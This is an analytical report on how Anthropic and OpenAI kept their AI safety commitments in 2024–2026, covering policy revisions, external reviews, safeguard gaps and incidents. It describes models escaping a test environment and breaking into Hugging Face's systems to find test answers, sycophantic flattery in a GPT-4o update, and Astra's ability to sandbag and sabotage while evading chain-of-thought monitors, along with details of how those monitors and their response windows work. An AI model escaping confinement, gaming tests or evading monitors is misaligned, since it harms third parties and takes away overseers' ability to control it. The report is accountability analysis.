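Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people think its pause promise was more binding than it was. Karnofsky expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression.

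Anthropic had encouraged that impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls itself "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards in its opening sentence, which doesn't mention the exception. When the company widened the exception in version 2.0, it said it was "maintaining our commitment." So Anthropic used a right it had reserved, but critics had good reason to feel misled about how firm the promise was.

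Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably. They considered three options for a company that couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which they thought was the best option.

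They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model despite a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They doubted that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to high risks in a risk report. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

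### METR's review of the first risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report together with version 3.0. In one section, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this section with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

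Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, its questions weren't detailed enough, and people find it hard to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument didn't account for AI possibly speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it.

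METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the absence of public reports, since Opus 4.6's release, of the model automating an important field. A company can't have this second kind of evidence on launch day. METR also reviewed a revised version of the section, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* again finds the support inadequate.

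The review came out on 8 May, 73 days after the report. The table compares this with METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026, including its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

| Anthropic document | Published | METR's review | Delay | Models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February | 12 March | 30 days | Sonnet 4.6 |
| February risk report, automated research | 24 February | 8 May | 73 days | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
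| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | 67 days | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August | 5 November | 83 days | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |

When a review is compulsory, Anthropic's policy is to ask for public comments within 30 days after the reviewer receives the report. None of these reviews was compulsory, so the delays did not break a promise. But because of the delays, Anthropic had always released a newer model by the time the public could read an independent opinion.

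METR can evaluate models faster by running fewer tests. It published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, after running the model on only 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

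### The August report and the missing filters

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, within its six-month limit. The report described the company's models as of 15 July, which was as far back as version 3.4 of the policy allowed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

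Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

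The report also described a gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of the risk from known biological and chemical weapons after finding it.

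Less than fourteen months passed between the launch of ASL-3 and the end of the period that the August report covers, so the filters were probably missing from these conversations for most of that time. The danger may have been small, because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public. Still, the gap weakens the best example of the old policy's success. Anthropic had its safeguards ready on launch day, but for most of a year it unknowingly failed to apply them everywhere they were needed.

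The disclosure is partly due to the new policy, which requires each risk report to describe notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report. A system card would come out too early to reveal a failure of this kind.

### How Anthropic came to meet its research threshold

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold for automating research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

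Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If the computing power a company uses for training and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

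Anthropic clarified this definition twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic specified that the definition meant double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as met if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Both changes may be sensible, but each time Anthropic chose the reading that made the threshold harder to reach.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

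The public statement was therefore accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close the figure was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The main issue was now a speed-up that fell short of full automation, which METR had criticised the February report for overlooking.

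On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

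Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and interviews with staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has a much better-informed outside opinion than it had in May, but can't check the reasoning behind it.

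Five days later, in the documents for its planned stock market flotation, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's study may not have prompted the announcement.

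Under version 3.4, the announcement made the promises to delay apply only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its rivals had strong safeguards. It did not automatically stop anything. A risk report on a highly capable model must also undergo external review if it is heavily redacted. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

The old policy had a very similar threshold, AI R&D-5, which called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the exception for competitors. We can't know which it would have chosen, but the February 2026 change removed a decision that Anthropic might otherwise have faced before the end of the year.

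### The "not a safe AI company" statement

A public statement of 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of the pause promise. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

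The physicist Max Tegmark also signed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, criticised Anthropic over the same race.

The criticism of the pause promise is factually correct, and Anthropic's announcement of 10 November made it more pressing, but it does not establish that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. When version 3.0 came out, Williams and Freund noted that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to go ahead with internal and public models in such a structured way. Critics have more material to examine at Anthropic partly because it publishes more.

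Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also push its competitors towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He wants the industry to slow down, but still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

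Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is close to what the company promised in 2023, but it covers releases rather than development. Amodei described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise over time, and until that happens, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

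## OpenAI: testing cut short in 2024 and 2025, training paused in 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, but OpenAI kept a similar one in its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 OpenAI found that a new model, Astra, might be dangerous enough for the promise to apply. It paused some of its work, added safeguards and released the model 27 days after the finding. OpenAI had been less cautious in 2024 and 2025, when it cut the time for safety tests and overruled its own expert testers.

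### A week for GPT-4o and days for later models

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said staff had completed the tests, but the schedule was too tight and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

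These accounts are compatible, because a team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to look into an odd result. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a follow-up analysis finished after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card rated the model "medium" for persuasion, which the rules at the time allowed, so an earlier result might not have changed the launch. OpenAI published that card on 8 August, 87 days after the model launched.

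In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person said testers had six months with GPT-4, and another said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Former employees also complained that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it sold. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical", that automation had made its tests quicker, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

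Four days after that report, OpenAI made automated testing part of its official policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed tests that suited the faster pace. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides beforehand which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or long sessions with outside experts, are optional. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can ask for one if it wants more evidence.

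Automated tests are a sensible response to a release every seven weeks, since staff can repeat them on each new version with little effort. But they mostly detect the dangers their designers thought of. The GPT-4 testers who needed two months were presumably finding dangers that nobody had anticipated.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when this could harm them. People posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas or supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

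OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model by talking to it, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the favourable results. It relied on the results and launched the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

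The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used that approval to judge whether the training had worked. A model that flattered users would do well at both stages. The expert testers were much better placed to notice the problem, and they did so in time, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when they disagreed with the data.

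OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, test for sycophancy, and let some users try updates early and comment on them.

The Preparedness Framework didn't help here because it covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nine days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework, saying other policies were better suited to it. That may be right, but the sycophancy case shows that those policies required little at the time.

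### What the framework requires at High and Critical

Both of OpenAI's 2026 cases concerned cybersecurity. The table gives the framework's rules for that area at the High and Critical levels.

| Level | What the model can do | Before public release | During development and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful security flaws automatically | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | High-standard security, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
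| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is partly based on speed. A model reaches it if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI is concerned that new risks would then appear faster than its staff could identify them.

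The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use. But it objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, since OpenAI's own leaders decide what counts as "sufficiently".

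OpenAI may also relax its requirements in response to competitors. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it can lower its own under these conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

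These conditions are fairly demanding, and the last one limits a race to the bottom because OpenAI would always have to remain somewhat more protective than its worst competitor. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If similar models are already on sale with weak safeguards, the group could conclude that one more adds little danger. OpenAI would have to announce a formal adjustment, but the framework doesn't require it to announce this reasoning.

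### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguards

Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on 10 December 2025 that the company was planning as though its new models could reach the High level. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity.

Under the framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. A model that is good at hacking might get round the software that confines and monitors it, so OpenAI is supposed to protect against this before using the model widely inside the company. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, however, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

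OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

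The text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI requires the misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears in the nearby explanation of the risk, where OpenAI describes how a model with both abilities could escape its controls. This gives OpenAI's reading some basis, but explaining why a rule exists doesn't normally create an exception to it.

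Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it is odd that the company would skip the safeguards because it had not shown that a model had an ability it couldn't measure. Under the same framework, OpenAI is supposed to assume the higher plausible level of ability for models that might deliberately do badly in tests. If it had made a similar assumption about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied.

OpenAI had written the disputed passage and had at least eight weeks' notice that a model might reach High, so it could have clarified the text before the launch. Instead it gave its interpretation in the launch documents, when it was already convenient, and no outside body had the authority to decide whether the interpretation was correct.

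### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. To measure their full abilities, it made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in public products.

The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected, stopped and publicly disclosed the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried it out and said that its own security team had also noticed the unusual activity.

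OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models but was not running them on this test. It had concentrated them on models that staff used for everyday work and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

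OpenAI also had earlier warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour that led to the breach first appeared in the company's research environment in May, more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Both stories draw on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which described the breach as a failure of alignment as well as security.

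The incident exposed a gap in frameworks that require safeguards only after tests have shown a model to be dangerous. Here the test caused the damage, because OpenAI removed protections to measure the models and did not replace them with others strong enough for what it might find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI was protecting other people better from its customers' use of the models than from its own.

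Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

### Four weeks from the finding to the release

OpenAI first reacted by no longer running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

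Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The concerns about it came from separate tests in early August, on which it did so well that OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the later breach emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
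| July | Models under test break into Hugging Face's systems, and on 21 July OpenAI confirms that they were its own |
| After the incident | OpenAI restricts research and pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold and promises to revise the framework |
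| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a system card |

Some of the evidence for the Critical rating came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this second test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

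eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause narrower than the word implies, since OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and one large run for longer. The large run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the September release didn't depend on it. OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs after 28 August.

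Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

### The new safeguards and what monitoring costs

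OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work in which a model runs code, so that a model that breaks through one barrier should still be unable to reach the internet or another internal network. It encrypts saved copies of Astra and limits who can use them. Before staff can use a new Astra model widely as a coding agent, the model must pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests can block internal use. OpenAI's 2025 rules for public launches had no equivalent for models used inside the company.

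The most expensive change is to monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

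Together, these limits could give a model about an hour to act before anyone stops it. That is much better than no monitoring, but AI agents often work several times faster than people, so a model could do a lot of damage in that hour. In the public version of Astra, OpenAI added a system that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is an overstatement, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs and the estimate applies only to inference, the running of a model. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the computing power used for inference overall. The figure also varies a lot between kinds of work.

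The rules first applied to reinforcement learning and to tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After 7 August, OpenAI extended them to every use of Astra with tools. The extension made sense after the July incident, when the company misjudged which activities needed watching.

### What changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in several safety tests. The table gives three of the main results.

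| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | No attempts |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

The second test is the most relevant to the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and placed tempting targets around them, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products, so Sol's 56 per cent doesn't mean it behaves this way for ordinary users.

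The difference is too large to dismiss. But a company that has just had a public accident will work especially hard to prevent the same one, so a clean result on a test inspired by that accident is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. OpenAI made a similar point six days after the release, when it revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training. It added that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them.

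The comparison of refusals probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat. For the system card's fixed set of these tests, OpenAI had told the attacking AI systems to find prompts that worked on its earlier models, so those models were likely to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned more than the particular tricks it was trained on. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36 per cent of the time. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch attempts that get past the model.

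Astra also became better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. Its success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so its failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

Astra was worse than Sol in one important respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that this happened mainly when it had asked for such behaviour. But the new monitoring relies partly on reading the chain of thought, so the safeguard OpenAI had just made compulsory was less reliable for Astra, the model that most needed it. The detectors that inspect the model's internal activity may partly compensate.

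### The incident, the framework or outside attention

OpenAI's explanations of the slowdown were not entirely consistent. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a more general reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Altman also supported slower development across the industry.

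The two-week training pause was most likely a response to the incident. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to make its infrastructure more secure. The slowdown had also begun before the finding about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that an OpenAI engineer, Michael Dalton, said at a security conference earlier in the week of that announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The company's posts give no exact dates for the pause, so part of it may have fallen after 7 August.

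The framework better explains the measures that applied to Astra alone. Once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it paused Astra work that fell short of the new security rules, monitored every use of the model with tools, and tested its public safeguards more heavily. OpenAI might have taken some of these steps anyway. But staff could compare the new results with the framework's definition of Critical, which they had written long before, and the framework required protection for such a model during development. Without that rule, OpenAI could have waited until launch to address Astra's risks.

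The role of outside attention is harder to assess. Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. The administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release when OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra. A page on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes calls in Congress for new measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety.

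In the two months before the breach, models were already breaking out of test environments, but OpenAI's own rules did not lead it to pause training. It paused only after the models had harmed another company and the public had learned of it or was about to. This suggests that internal warnings weren't enough. The harm and the publicity came so close together that we can't tell which mattered more.

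It is also unclear how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a date for Astra before 7 August. The company spent the 27 days between the finding and the release strengthening and testing its safeguards, but the delay may have been shorter than that.

### Whether the pause met the framework's text

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI did less than the framework requires. On 7 August it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules, and by 18 August some training and testing of Astra complied and was going ahead. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework.

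OpenAI has two reasonable replies. One is that on 7 August it had not found that Astra was Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out. This reply is weak, because elsewhere in the framework OpenAI asks for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" for models that it only forecasts will reach that level. The better reply is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the necessary safeguards. On the day of the finding, the company described stricter controls and allowed work to continue only where they were in place. If those controls met a Critical standard, the halt could have lasted a few hours without breaking the rule.

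Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether they did, because the framework describes a High standard for security and safeguards but leaves the Critical standard for later. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the April 2025 version was still in force, and the company had announced only that it was working on a new one.

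"Expect" is weaker than "promise", so this was not a clear breach. But it removed the main benefit of writing a rule in advance, because OpenAI set the Critical standard after it had a Critical model and while it was preparing to sell that model. By then, the people setting the standard knew what the company would have to give up to meet it.

On the evidence available, OpenAI acted in the spirit of its rule and probably complied with a lenient reading of it. It recognised the danger before release, announced it within a day, made real sacrifices and published a detailed system card at launch, whereas GPT-4o's had come almost three months after launch. In February, OpenAI had chosen the reading that suited it. In August, it could have argued that Astra was not yet proven to be Critical, but it acted without waiting for proof.

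### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels it had only imagined when it wrote the document. It said it would bring the new safeguards together "across training and deployment" and take more account of the environments in which models operate, but it gave no deadline.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, almost sixteen weeks later. It did publish several parts of what such a document might contain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The goal is a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face problem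 developed, months before any launch. But OpenAI called its proposals initial guidelines and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and how it responds to incidents. Outsiders can use it to learn what OpenAI does now, but it doesn't replace a rule about when OpenAI must stop.

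OpenAI kept launching products before it published the rewritten framework. By the end of September it had added two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, to Astra's system card, along with "dots", continuously running agents based on Astra. Staff may have assessed each of these carefully under the new internal practices, but the published framework was still the one from April 2025. OpenAI wrote that version when it had no Critical models, and said it expected to revise its rules before it had any.

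On 16 November, 74 days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangements for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. With that access, the evaluators could find out whether the monitoring now covers every test it should, which OpenAI got wrong in July. They will find it harder to judge whether the safeguards for a Critical model are good enough until OpenAI publishes the standard those safeguards are meant to meet.

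## How well companies kept the White House and Seoul pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own frameworks, which makes it hard to compare how well each kept its commitments. Many companies made identically worded promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Researchers and campaigners have since graded the companies on those promises, mostly using what the companies themselves published.

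### The eight White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight companies that signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

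The companies promised to start immediately and to continue until laws covered the same issues, but the text set no deadlines and nobody had the job of checking. The first seven companies' promises applied only to new models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, while the September group's applied only to new models more powerful than the company's own best.

### How Wang and colleagues turned promises into scores

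*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

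A company scored one on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This let each company control its own score through what it chose to publish. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

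The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the combinations, but chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, because about half the final scores were ones. Wang and colleagues partly blame the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is unclear what a company must do to satisfy a promise of "protecting children". The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct pointed the opposite way.

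Under this method, a company that kept a promise privately gets the same zero as one that ignored it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them, which is reasonable, since otherwise everyone has to take the companies' word for it. But a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

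Companies also have a legitimate reason not to disclose how they secure model weights, because the details could help a thief. However, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can publish useful information without revealing everything.

### The results for early and later signatories

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the averages for each commitment. Its last two columns show totals of the study's individual scores for the July and September 2023 groups.

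| Commitment | All 16 | First seven | Next eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, with inside and outside experts | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | 38% | 0% or 13% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 97% |
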